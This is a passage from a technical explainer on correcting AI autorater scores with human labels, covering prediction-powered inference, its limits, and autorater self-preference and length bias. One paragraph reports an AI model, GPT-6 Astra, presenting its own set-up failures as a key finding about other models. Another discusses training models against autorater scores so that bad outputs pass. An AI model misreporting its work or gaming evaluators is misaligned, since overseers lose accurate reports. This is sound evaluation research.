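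The gap is largest for weak autoraters, because Rogan-Gladen divides by J. In simulations with 2,000 outputs and an autorater that was right 60% of the time on both good and bad outputs, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from basic PPI.

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with each of three other models. They used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as autoraters and a random 10% of the votes as labels, and repeated each test 1,000 times. The average widths of the 90% intervals were:

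| Method | Interval width |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| Basic PPI | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| PPI++ | 0.27 to 0.30 |

PPI++ intervals contained the true win rate about as often as intended. The Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained it, but only because they covered most of the possible range.

The comparison did not include human labels alone. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 labels in each test would give a 90% interval between 0.24 and 0.26 wide, narrower than any of the corrected intervals. The autoraters were weak on this task, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, so their scores could add little information. PPI++ was clearly the best of the corrections, but these results give no reason to think that the autorater saved any labels.

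### When labels are scarce

With large samples, PPI++ is in theory never less precise than human labels alone, since the weight on the autorater scores can fall to zero. But the developer has to estimate that weight from the labels, and with few labels the estimate is poor. A useless autorater will then get a small nonzero weight by chance, which adds noise.

Mani and colleagues calculated that, for normally distributed scores and an unlimited test set, PPI++ improves on human labels alone only if the correlation between labels and autorater scores exceeds 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.07 for 200. The autorater in the running example has a correlation of 0.61, well above both thresholds. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, also found that PPI++ can do worse than human labels alone when labels are scarce. They trace the problem to ordinary regression,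 whose slopes are unstable in small samples, and propose more robust kinds of regression.

The usual confidence interval doesn't reflect this problem because it is calculated as if the estimated weight were known in advance. Mani and colleagues prove that this always makes the interval narrower than the one from human labels alone, even when the estimate is less accurate. In an experiment on protein-structure data, with 20 labels and a correlation of 0.81, these intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from human labels alone.

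A remedy is cross-fitting, in which the developer splits the labels into two halves, estimates the weight on one half, applies it to the other, swaps the halves and averages the two results. This removes a small bias from using the same labels twice, and in the protein experiment it brought coverage back to the level of human labels alone. However, it also makes the weight less precise. If the autorater is useless, cross-fitting increases the variance by 11% with 20 labels and by 1% with 200.

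Arawjo derived rules of thumb from simulations: an autorater is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2. With the autorater, 100 human labels are worth 167 labels alone when ρ² is 0.4, and 125 when it is 0.2. The running example's ρ² of 0.375 is just below the 0.4 threshold. Arawjo's software does not report a corrected result from fewer than 15 human labels.

### Measured savings

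Experiments on real data have mostly found that PPI++ makes 100 human labels worth between 120 and 160.

*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2024) measured the gain on three tasks. For the accuracy of image classifiers, with each classifier's own confidence in place of an autorater, 100 labels gave an estimate as precise as about 150 labels alone would. The gain was similar for models that predict the effects of protein mutations, although basic PPI did worse there than human labels alone. On 16,000 Chatbot Arena votes covering 20 language models, 100 labels were equivalent to 120 to 125 with GPT-4o-mini as the autorater, and to between 120 and 135 with other language models.

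The gains can be larger if the developer first divides the outputs into groups, or strata, as Fisch, Maynez and colleagues propose in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024). Their method estimates a separate weight for each group, which helps if the autorater is accurate on some kinds of output and poor on others. The developer can also collect more labels in groups where the autorater's errors vary most. Fisch and colleagues prove that, when labels are spread in proportion to group size, the method's large-sample variance is never higher than that of PPI++.

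They tested it on two language tasks, forming ten groups by the autorater's score. The table gives the largest reductions in interval width compared with human labels alone, and what they imply for the value of the labels:

| Task (2024 results) | Method | Narrower by up to | 100 labels worth up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether summaries are faithful to the source | PPI++ | 10% | 123 |
| Whether summaries are faithful to the source | Stratified | 20% | 156 |
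| Whether sources support answers | PPI++ | 20% | 156 |
| Whether sources support answers | Stratified | 30% | 204 |

Fisch and colleagues describe 300 labels combined with autorater scores on the summary task as roughly equal to 600 labels used alone. The 20% reduction in confidence interval width corresponds to only about 470 labels, so 600 looks too high.

Both autoraters in these tests gave probabilities, so it was possible to form ten groups with different error patterns. A pass-or-fail autorater allows only two groups based on its score. In the running example, the best division of 200 labels is 133 passes and 67 rejections, which would reduce the margin only from ±0.055 to ±0.054.

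Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimated what share of the top four results in Amazon product search was relevant, using 30 human-labeled queries and 60,000 queries scored by Claude 3 Sonnet. Adding the Claude scores reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 percentage points, about what 48 human-labeled queries would give on their own. Scoring the 60,000 queries cost $946, but Divekar found that 3,000 queries, or 100 per human-labeled query, would have given nearly the same precision for roughly $47.

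### Why the saving rarely exceeds half the labels

A better autorater increases ρ², so fewer human labels are needed for the same precision. But Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when the autorater is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many outputs the autorater scores.

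Here "no more accurate" means that the autorater agrees with people on a share of outputs that is at least 0.5 but no higher than θ, the evaluated model's true score. On yes-or-no questions, where the autorater judges an answer by answering the question itself, this share is the autorater's accuracy and θ is the evaluated model's accuracy.

The proof has two parts. The first shows that no unbiased method has a lower variance than PPI++ with the best weight. It uses the Cramér-Rao bound, which limits how precise an unbiased estimate can be, given the information in the data. The value of a label therefore depends only on ρ², and the second part shows that ρ² can't exceed one half.

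The second part is easiest to follow in a version that Dorner and colleagues give for numeric scores:

1. Replace each autorater score with r, the probability that an output with that score is good. In the running example, r is 0.75 for a pass and 0.125 for a rejection.
2. Among outputs with the same r, human labels still vary, with a variance of r(1 − r). More autorater scores can't remove this variation, so its average is the variance that remains in PPI++.
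3. Imagine guessing each human label at random, saying "good" with probability r. The guess is wrong with probability 2r(1 − r), exactly twice the variance in step 2.
4. If the autorater is no more accurate than the evaluated model, these guesses aren't either, so they are wrong at least 1 − θ of the time. The remaining variance is therefore at least (1 − θ)/2.
5. The human labels have a total variance of θ(1 − θ). Dividing shows that at least 1/(2θ) of it remains, so each label is worth at most 2θ labels.

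Since θ can't exceed 1, the limit is never above 2, and it is lower for weaker models. At a true score of 0.9, 200 human labels can be worth at most 360. To reach that limit, an autorater must agree with people on 90% of outputs and never pass a bad one. The autorater in the running example agrees with people on 88% of this model's outputs, which makes the 200 human labels worth 264.

For the model with a true score of 0.5, the same autorater agrees with people 80% of the time, so the theorem's condition doesn't hold. Dorner and colleagues extend the result to such cases. If the autorater makes ε times as many mistakes as the model produces bad outputs, with ε no greater than 1, each human label is worth at most 2/ε labels used without the autorater. This limit rises as the autorater gets better relative to the model. Here ε is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the limit is 5, far above the actual value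 of 1.6.

High agreement with people doesn't guarantee that an autorater will reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose an autorater passes 90% of good outputs and 90% of bad ones. For a model with a true score of 0.9, it agrees with people on 82% of outputs and its raw score is exactly right. But its verdicts don't help distinguish good outputs from bad ones, so PPI++ gives them no weight. The developer can't know that the raw score is right without measuring the average error, which takes as many labels as measuring the true score directly.

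### Experiments on the limit

Using three benchmarks and models from 2024 and earlier, Dorner and colleagues calculated the most that a human label could be worth when combined with autorater scores. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the autorater answered each question itself and marked the evaluated model's answer correct if the two matched. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B served as autoraters. Each label was worth less than two labels used without an autorater, and often much less, except when the strongest models evaluated the far weaker Llama 2 7B.

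The results were similar on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 replaced experts who compared chatbot answers. Combined with GPT-4's judgments, one expert label was worth nearly two labels used alone for some of the six models, but always less than two. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, a label was also worth less than two, even when the strongest model in the test evaluated the weakest.

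Using numeric scores instead of pass or fail helped somewhat. The autorater, Llama 3.1 405B, gave the probability that it assigned to the evaluated model's answer, which increased the value of a label for every model on MMLU. That value stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet but rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5 percentage points less accurate than the autorater.

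These experiments can't show how many human labels a current autorater would save. The theorem applies to any generation of models because it depends only on how the autorater's accuracy compares with the quality of the evaluated model's outputs. If both improve equally, the limit still holds.

### Cases outside the limit

The theorem assumes that judging an output is about as hard as producing it. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do, and for others a developer may have enough data to train a specialized autorater. In either case, the autorater can be more accurate than even the best models, which can save more human labels. A strong autorater can also save more labels when it evaluates a cheap, weak model.

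Side-by-side comparisons often fall outside the condition too, because the win rate between two models of similar quality is near 0.5, and most autoraters agree with people more often than that. In these comparisons, the autorater is usually too inaccurate to double the value of each label. At a win rate of 0.5, an autorater that is equally accurate whichever model people prefer must be right about 85% of the time to do so. The autoraters that Chen and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena were right less than 75% of the time.

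Stratified sampling can exceed the limit if the autorater is better than the evaluated model on some groups of outputs, even if it is worse overall. Dorner and colleagues looked for such groups in the 57 subjects of MMLU. When GPT-4 evaluated the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.1 405B, a human label combined with autorater scores was worth less than two human labels alone in every subject. It was worth more than two in six subjects when Claude 3.5 Sonnet evaluated GPT-4, and in one subject when Llama 3.1 405B did.

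The proof also covers only unbiased estimates of one model's score. It does not cover methods that accept some bias for lower variance, such as constrained maximum likelihood, or estimates of the gap between two models. When estimating a gap, a developer can choose both weights together so that more of the error cancels. But choosing different weights for every pair can produce inconsistent rankings, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A.

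Leaderboards often use earlier votes to choose which models to compare next, so the labels are not a simple random sample. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) correct for this by dividing each vote's contribution by the probability that the platform would choose that pair of models. They also give each pair its own weight λ, because an autorater may predict people's preferences better for some pairs than for others. In simulations, the method reduced evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision.

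Sargent and colleagues also prove that the platform has to keep collecting human votes. If votes on a pair of models are noisy and the chance of choosing that pair shrinks toward zero, no well-behaved estimate of the pair's win rate can have an error that shrinks at the usual rate, in proportion to one over the square root of the total number of votes. This holds for any autorater, however good, because its scores can't replace the missing information about how people vote.

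This result and the theorem of Dorner and colleagues both assume that the autorater's errors on the evaluated model are unknown until people label that model's outputs. If the developer already knew the autorater's sensitivity and specificity, unlimited autorater scores would determine θ without new human labels. Saving more than half the labels on a frontier model therefore usually requires information about the autorater's errors from another source, such as human labels on older models.

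## Why an autorater's errors differ from one model to the next

Human labels on older models' outputs can correct a new model's score only if constancy holds, meaning that the autorater's errors affect every model alike. Such errors also preserve the models' ranking on a pass-or-fail scale, whereas errors that depend on the model can put the models in the wrong order.

A single autorater can make both kinds of error. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 clinical questions from practicing US physicians. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 5, than the other seven autoraters did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. The likely explanation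 is that Terra is strict with every model, which doesn't change their order, but less strict with its own answers, which can.

Many autoraters also favor whichever answer comes first in a side-by-side comparison. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that autoraters from four families of open-weight models picked a different winner in 55.4% of comparisons when the answers swapped places. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and counted these reversals as ties. This stops position from favoring either model, but it also shrinks the measured gap between the two models.

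### Preference for the autorater's own outputs

Each of Ansari and colleagues' eight autoraters ranked its own answer higher than the other seven ranked it. The gap averaged 1.22 places and ranged from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Comparing different autoraters' rankings of the same answer separates self-preference from quality. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other autoraters also ranked Opus first overall, and its own ranking was only 0.97 places more favorable than theirs. The 99.4% figure alone would therefore overstate its bias. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of competitors, yet this was still higher than where the other autoraters ranked it.

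The usual precautions of hiding the models' names and supplying scoring criteria made little difference to self-preference. The main test hid the names, and showing them on 200 of the questions reduced the average self-preference by 0.09 places. Removing the criteria on 100 questions left it at 1.26. The autoraters therefore seem to respond to something in the text itself. The task mattered more. When the models played doctors in simulated consultations, the average self-preference was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell to 0.89. A developer who has measured an autorater's self-preference on one task can't assume it will be the same on another.

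This study compares each autorater with the other autoraters, because the physicians' review was incomplete. If seven autoraters undervalue an answer, the more favorable ranking from the model that wrote it may be closer to the physicians' judgment. The study also included no answers written by people, so it doesn't show whether autoraters favor models' answers over people's. Such a preference would matter when an evaluation holds models to a human standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. An autorater that favored model-written work could rank the six correctly and still overstate how close they are to that standard.

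A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability doesn't reduce self-preference and can increase it, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

### Related models and shared training

Using a different model as the autorater doesn't solve the problem if the two are related. Awuni and colleagues tested the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families, with 9,312 judgments on 194 prompts, and no autorater judged its own outputs. The table shows the average share of support each family's answers received, with a win counting as 1 and a tie as one half:

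| Family that wrote the answer | From its own family's autorater | From the other three families |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Each family did better with its own autorater, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and by 6.7 on average. Yi's autorater gave Yi's answers 49.7% support, but an autorater without a family preference would have given them about 42%, because they were the weakest of the four. Comparing the 49.7% with the 50.1% that Yi's autorater gave the other families' answers would hide this preference. The same comparison makes Qwen's autorater look twice as biased as it is, because Qwen's answers were the strongest.

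Awuni and colleagues also checked the result against human labels. On 248 comparisons where two human raters agreed, they estimated the effect of a shared family with and without the human verdict in the regression. The estimate hardly changed, from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds. Between answers that people judged alike, a shared family multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.5. This is direct evidence against constancy, which is about outputs with the same human label. But the human labels were noisy, so small differences in quality could explain part of the effect.

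Familiar wording may account for much of an autorater's preference for answers from its own model family. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to the autorater. Answers from its own family were about twice as probable per token (a word or part of one) as answers from other families. Adding this measure to the regression reduced the family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference.

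A family preference of 6.7 points is large compared with the gaps between models on leaderboards. In a snapshot of the top ten models on AlpacaEval 2.0, it exceeded eight of the nine gaps between neighboring models, and the median gap was 1.09 points. But other experiments have found much weaker preferences. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters score the same stories. The autorater's character shifted the scores, but autoraters favored stories from their own character or family only slightly.

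Developers often train a new model on answers that an older one wrote, and may later use the older model, or a related one, as the autorater. The new model has learned the older model's phrasing and the qualities of its answers, so its outputs may resemble the autorater's as closely as those of a model from the same family. Researchers call the resulting advantage preference leakage. Choosing an autorater from a different company doesn't prevent it if that company's model supplied the training data.

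### Mistakes that the autorater doesn't recognize

An autorater may also favor a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated this from self-preference. They took questions that an autorater had answered wrongly and measured how often it chose its own wrong answer over a better one. They repeated the test with another model's wrong answer to the same question in place of the autorater's. If the autorater favors its own work, it should choose the replacement less often than it chose its own answer.

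On a set of competition mathematics problems, Gemma 2 27B chose its own wrong solutions 42.7% of the time and other models' wrong solutions 41.3% of the time, so nearly all of its apparent self-preference came from failing to recognize the better solution. Across 37,448 comparisons that reproduced four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after controlling for how often the judge chose other models' wrong solutions, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance.

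The remainder was sometimes large. On MMLU, Qwen 2.5 models chose their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, by 2.8 percentage points for the smallest model tested and 19.3 for the largest. This fits the finding that stronger models aren't fairer. The control may also hide some bias, because it would count a preference for the autorater's own model family as ordinary error if some replacement answers came from that family.

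For constancy, it doesn't help much that these mistakes have little to do with authorship. Suppose an autorater passes 90% of good answers. It rejects 90% of wrong answers to questions it can solve itself, but only 40% of wrong answers to questions it can't. Its specificity on a model then depends on which questions that model gets wrong:

| Evaluated model | True score | Share of its wrong answers on questions the autorater also fails | Specificity | Raw score |
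|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, fails different questions | 0.50 | 40% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Weak, fails the same questions | 0.50 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Strong | 0.80 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.82 |

The two weak models are equally good, but the one that shares the autorater's blind spots scores 10 points higher. Overlapping training data could produce this pattern even if the autorater has no preference for familiar style.

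The autorater has low specificity on the strong model's answers for a different reason. The strong model gets the easy questions right, so most of its mistakes are on questions that are hard for the autorater too. Its raw score is only 4 points higher than it would be with a specificity of 0.70, because it makes few mistakes. But the autorater passes half of those mistakes, compared with 30% of the first model's. If the autorater stays the same as models improve, we should therefore expect its specificity to fall, even if it treats all models alike.

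*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models during Epoch AI's tests. GPT-6 Astra gave the models too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An autorater that doesn't check the set-up can easily miss this mistake and judge the write-up sound.

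### Length and style

Longer answers tend to score higher. For the clinical questions, Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better and a score 0.59 points higher, after controlling for which model wrote it. In eight-turn consultations, the difference in rank was 2.70 places.

Not all of this is error, since a longer clinical answer may contain something that physicians want. Length becomes a problem for constancy when the autorater treats long and short answers differently even though people judge them equally good or bad. Suppose it rejects 75% of short bad answers but only 55% of long ones. Its specificity on a model is then 0.70 if a quarter of that model's bad answers are long, and 0.60 if three quarters are. In the earlier example, a difference this large put models A and B in the wrong order, even though their true scores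 were 5 points apart.

Length is easy to measure and correct for, but style is harder. Awuni and colleagues found that a general measure of how similar two texts are didn't predict which answer the autorater preferred, but that measure might not detect the use of headings, lists or cautious phrasing.

The causes also interact differently from task to task. Ansari and colleagues' autoraters showed less self-preference on answers that were longer than usual for the model, but more on longer consultations. A length correction that works on one task could therefore make scores worse on another.

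### Models selected on the autorater's scores

The errors described so far arise without anyone optimizing a model for the autorater's scores. A developer who uses those scores to improve a model also selects for outputs that the autorater mistakenly rates highly.

Suppose the model with a true score of 0.5 writes two responses to each prompt and submits one that the autorater passes, if there is one. Or suppose it keeps writing until a response passes. The same autorater then evaluates the submitted responses and gives the same verdicts as before:

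| Responses written per prompt | True score | Raw score | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Two | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| As many as needed | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Selection improves the model, but the raw score rises much faster than the true score. With the original error rates, a true score of 0.65 would give a raw score of 0.69, not 0.84. In the last row, the autorater's specificity is zero because selection has already removed every bad response it could have caught. Correcting the raw score there with the original error rates would give an impossible true score of 1.17.

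Training on an autorater's scores has a similar effect, because it makes passing responses more likely, including bad ones that pass by mistake. A model can learn to produce those bad responses more often than it did before training. The table leaves this out because its model only chooses among responses it would have written anyway.

Choosing among finished models is a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a developer trains ten versions with the same true score, and the autorater's bias varies between them with a standard deviation of 3 points. The version with the highest raw score will be about 4.6 points above the average of the ten. Testing on more prompts won't remove this gap. Using a different autorater for the final evaluation helps only to the extent that the two autoraters make different mistakes.

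### Changes over time

Error rates can change when either the autorater or its prompt changes. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) reports an essay-scoring experiment that added context and three sample essays to the instructions. It measured agreement with human raters by Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two raters put the essays in the same order. For word choice on one essay task, GPT-4o's agreement rose from 0.45 to 0.55, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 0.55 to 0.51. GPT-4o improved on all five criteria for this task, and Llama got significantly worse on three. A prompt that improves one autorater may therefore make another worse.

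A new version of the same autorater may also score differently, as Garg's results on trained character suggest. If the developer rescores every model with the new version, the change affects them all, so their order may not change. But if one model was scored in March and another in September, a change in the autorater between those dates looks like a difference between the models. The developer can avoid this by keeping the old outputs and rescoring them, and can reuse the human labels on those outputs to measure the new version's error rates.

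An autorater's error rates can also change because people's standards change, even if the autorater stays the same. In the running example, suppose people become stricter and now reject 100 of the 500 responses they used to like. The autorater passes 90 of those 100. The true score falls to 0.40, while the raw score stays at 0.60. The autorater now passes 240 of 600 bad responses instead of 150 of 500, so its specificity has fallen from 0.70 to 0.60. Running the autorater on the old outputs again wouldn't reveal this change, because the human labels are out of date.

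### Measuring the differences with a regression

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, present a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for separating an autorater's general strictness from its treatment of particular models. It uses a regression on scores from both people and autoraters. For each score, the data record who gave it and which model wrote the output. The regression adds up four terms:

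φ = β₀ + β(rater) + β(model) + β(rater, model).

- β₀ is the overall average.
- β(rater) measures how lenient a rater is toward all models.
- β(model) measures how highly all raters score a model.
- β(rater, model) measures how much more lenient this rater is toward this model than the other terms predict.

The total, φ, is a position on a continuous scale, which cutpoints divide into the possible scores. The regression estimates the cutpoints along with the other terms. If c_j is the cutpoint above score j, the probability of a score of j or lower is

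1 / (1 + exp(φ − c_j)).

On a scale from 1 to 3 with cutpoints at −1 and 1, the probabilities of the three scores are 27%, 46% and 27% when φ = 0. For a stricter rater whose φ is 0.5 lower, they are 38%, 44% and 18%. Dubois and colleagues use this model because a 1–10 score is an ordered category, and the step from 3 to 4 may not mean the same as the step from 8 to 9. With only two scores, pass and fail, the model becomes an ordinary logistic regression.

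We estimate an autorater's self-preference by subtracting the gap between two models in human ratings from the gap in the autorater's ratings. Suppose people place model A 0.2 above model B on the φ scale, and an autorater built on model A places it 0.9 above. The difference of 0.7 is the autorater's extra preference for A, and it doubles the odds that an output from A will score above any given level. The autorater's general strictness cancels out because it affects both models equally, and the models' quality cancels out because people judged the same outputs. The individual β(rater, model) terms are less reliable because the data alone don't determine how much of a score comes from them and how much from the other terms.

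Dubois and colleagues fit the regression with Bayesian methods, which give a range of plausible values for each term. To test a term, they recommend fitting the regression with and without it, checking which version better predicts scores left out of the fit, and then seeing whether the term's 95% interval excludes zero. An effect can be real but too small to matter, so the developer can also decide in advance what counts as negligible, commonly anything between −0.18 and 0.18 on this scale.

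They demonstrate all of this on simulated scores. In their self-preference example, each of two autoraters appears to favor the model from its own family, but the intervals overlap, so they conclude that a firm answer would need more data.

The same framework can answer related questions with additional terms:

- With several people and several autoraters, it can treat each rater as a member of one of the two groups. It then estimates the average difference between the groups and how far each rater departs from its group, which helps when some raters have scored few outputs.
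- A term for each prompt shows which prompts receive low scores from everyone, and a term for each rater and prompt shows where particular raters disagree.
- A term for length shows whether raters favor longer outputs. Comparing its size for people and autoraters indicates how much of that is the autorater's error.

In one of the simulations, the raters agreed less than they would by chance (Krippendorff's α was below zero), mostly because the autoraters scored everything lower than people did. Agreement was much higher after Dubois and colleagues adjusted the simulated scores for each rater's general strictness. Low agreement can therefore come from an error that affects all models alike, but a single agreement figure doesn't show whether it does.

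A nonzero β(rater, model) term doesn't by itself show that the autorater's error rates differ between models. In the running example, two models with true scores of 0.50 and 0.70 get raw scores of 0.60 and 0.72 from an autorater with identical error rates on both. On the regression's scale, the models are 0.85 apart in human ratings and 0.54 apart in the autorater's. The regression would show a bias toward the weaker model, even though the autorater's errors only shrink the gap between the two.

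To test constancy on a pass-or-fail scale, the developer can instead predict the autorater's verdict on each output from its human label and check whether also knowing which model wrote the output improves the prediction. If constancy holds, knowing the model won't help, because the autorater passes outputs with the same human label at the same rate whichever model wrote them. This test needs human labels on outputs from every model being compared, including the new one.

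## Applying calibration labels from older models to a new one

Suppose people have labeled the outputs of some older models, but the developer has only autorater scores for a new one. The developer can measure the autorater's sensitivity and specificity on the older models and use those rates to correct the new model's raw score. This method, called shared calibration, needs no human labels for the new model, but it depends on constancy, meaning that the rates are the same for the new model as for the older ones. Self-preference, shared mistakes and the other causes described above can make the rates differ.

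### Why error-rate correction survives a change in quality

A new model is usually better or worse than the older ones, so its mix of good and bad outputs differs from the calibration set's. In the simulation described earlier, Lee and colleagues found that this difference alone doesn't bias the Rogan-Gladen estimate, provided the autorater passes outputs with a given human label at the same rate for the new model as for the older ones. They consider this condition plausible because developers normally use the same autorater and prompt for both.

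Other methods carry over quantities that depend on the mix. The table shows four methods applied to the model with a true score of 0.5 and a raw score of 0.6. The calibration labels come from one older model, and the autorater has the same error rates on both models.

| Method | Assumed equal for both models | Estimate if the older model's true score is 0.25 | Estimate if it is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
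| Reuse the older model's human score | True score | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Basic PPI | Average error | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Conditional calibration | Shares of passes and of rejections that are good | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Rogan-Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Basic PPI fails because the autorater's average error changes with the model's quality. On an older model with a true score of 0.75, false passes and false rejections balance, so the average error is zero and PPI subtracts nothing from the new model's autorater score of 0.60. On an older model with a true score of 0.25, the average error is 0.20, so PPI subtracts twice as much as it should. PPI's guarantee requires labels for a random sample of the evaluated model's own outputs, and the new model has no labeled outputs.

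### Why PPI turns into Rogan-Gladen

Changing the weight in PPI++ can repair the estimate, but only in one way. With labels from an older model, the formula becomes

older model's human score + λ·(new model's raw score − older model's raw score).

Under constancy, the gap in raw scores is J times the gap in true scores, so the formula moves the estimate a fraction λJ of the way from the older model's true score to the new model's. In the running example, J is 0.6, and the true scores are 0.75 for the older model and 0.50 for the new one. A weight of λ = 1 moves the estimate 60% of the way, to 0.60. The weight that minimizes variance on the older model is 0.6, which moves the estimate only 36% of the way, to 0.66, the same result as conditional calibration. Only a weight of 1/J, about 1.67, gives the new model's true score of 0.50.

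Fiedler proves that PPI++ with this weight gives exactly the same estimate as Rogan-Gladen for any set of labels and scores. The developer can therefore no longer choose the weight to reduce variance. With shared calibration, the weight grows as the autorater gets worse, whereas it shrinks toward zero when the labels are on the evaluated model itself. At J = 0.1, the weight turns a one-point error in the raw score into a ten-point error in the estimate.

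Switching methods doesn't avoid this. A weak autorater makes quality gaps look smaller than they are, and any method that recovers their true size without labels on the new model has to divide by J.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos et al., 2023) had already given the same correction. When only the class proportions change, it replaces its basic method with one that inverts the confusion matrix, which for two classes gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate. The paper applies this method to counting plankton in 2014 images from an underwater instrument, using a classifier trained on data up to 2012 and 421,238 labeled images from 2013 for calibration. The corrected interval contained the answer from hand labeling, unlike the interval from the classifier's uncorrected output.

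The same instrument photographed much the same things in both years. The main difference was how common plankton were among other organic matter, and the method allows that kind of change. A new language model, however, may make kinds of mistakes that no older model made, and the older labels don't show how the autorater scores them.

### The bias when the new model's error rates differ

Let q1 and q0 be the autorater's rates on the older models, and q1′ and q0′ its rates on the new one. The new model's raw score is

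θ·q1′ + (1 − θ)(1 − q0′).

With the old rates, it would have been θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0). The correction divides the difference between the two by the older models' J, so the corrected score has a bias of

[θ(q1′ − q1) + (1 − θ)(q0 − q0′)] / J.

Suppose specificity falls from 0.7 on the older models to 0.6 on the new one, whose true score is 0.50. The autorater now passes 650 of 1,000 responses instead of 600. The developer still subtracts 300 and divides by the older models' J of 0.6, which gives 583 good responses, or an estimated score of 0.58. If J had been 0.3 on the older models, the same 10-point fall would have doubled the error, giving an estimate of 0.67.

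The direction and size of the bias depend on which rate changes and on how good the new model is:

| True score | Specificity 10 points lower | Sensitivity 10 points lower | Both 10 points lower | Specificity 5 points lower, sensitivity 5 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.15 | −0.02 | +0.13 | +0.08 |
| 0.5 | +0.08 | −0.08 | 0 | +0.08 |
| 0.9 | +0.02 | −0.15 | −0.13 | +0.08 |

For a strong model, a change in sensitivity causes most of the bias, because nearly all of the model's outputs are good. If the autorater becomes less accurate on both good and bad outputs, the effects on the estimate partly cancel. If it becomes more lenient, as in the last column, the effects add up, and the bias is the same at every level of quality.

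The usual confidence interval doesn't account for this bias, and collecting more labels on the older models makes the interval less likely to contain the true value. When specificity has fallen to 0.6, an interval based on 200 calibration labels and unlimited autorater scores contains the true value of 0.50 only about half the time. With 800 calibration labels, it contains the true value about 3% of the time, because the interval is narrower but still centered on 0.58.

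The corrected score can be less accurate than the raw score. With the same fall in specificity, a true score of 0.75 gives a raw score of 0.775 and a corrected score of 0.79. At a true score of 0.50, correction still helps, because the raw score is 0.65 and the corrected score is 0.58.

If the developer knows which feature of the outputs changes the error rates, a weaker assumption is enough. In the earlier example, where the autorater is more lenient toward long answers, specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.6 when the share of bad answers that are long rises from a quarter to three quarters. Correcting the short and long answers separately, as Lee and colleagues suggest, gives an estimate of 0.50 instead of 0.58. This method can't correct for features the developer hasn't thought of.

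A developer can also carry over ranges instead of exact rates. If specificity was between 0.6 and 0.7 on every older model, and sensitivity was always 0.9, a raw score of 0.65 gives a true score between 0.50 and 0.58.

### Fiedler's tests of shared calibration

Fiedler first simulated two models with a true gap of 5 points. For each model, the autorater was as accurate on good outputs as on bad ones, but its J differed between the models.

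In one set of simulations, J differed by 0.05 between the two models and its overall level varied. The intervals from shared calibration missed the true gap too often even at moderate values of J, and more often at low ones. In another set, J was 0.3 for one model and up to 0.3 higher for the other. The bias grew with the difference, and at a difference of 0.3 the corrected gap had a larger bias and worse coverage than the raw gap. The raw gap is itself a poor estimate at J = 0.3, where a true gap of 5 points shows up as only 1.5 when the error rates are equal.

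PPI++ with labels on both models kept coverage close to 95% throughout. Rogan-Gladen with separate labels on each model avoided much of the bias but was noisier. In these simulations, sensitivity and specificity always rose together, so their effects on the score partly canceled, which may not happen with real autoraters.

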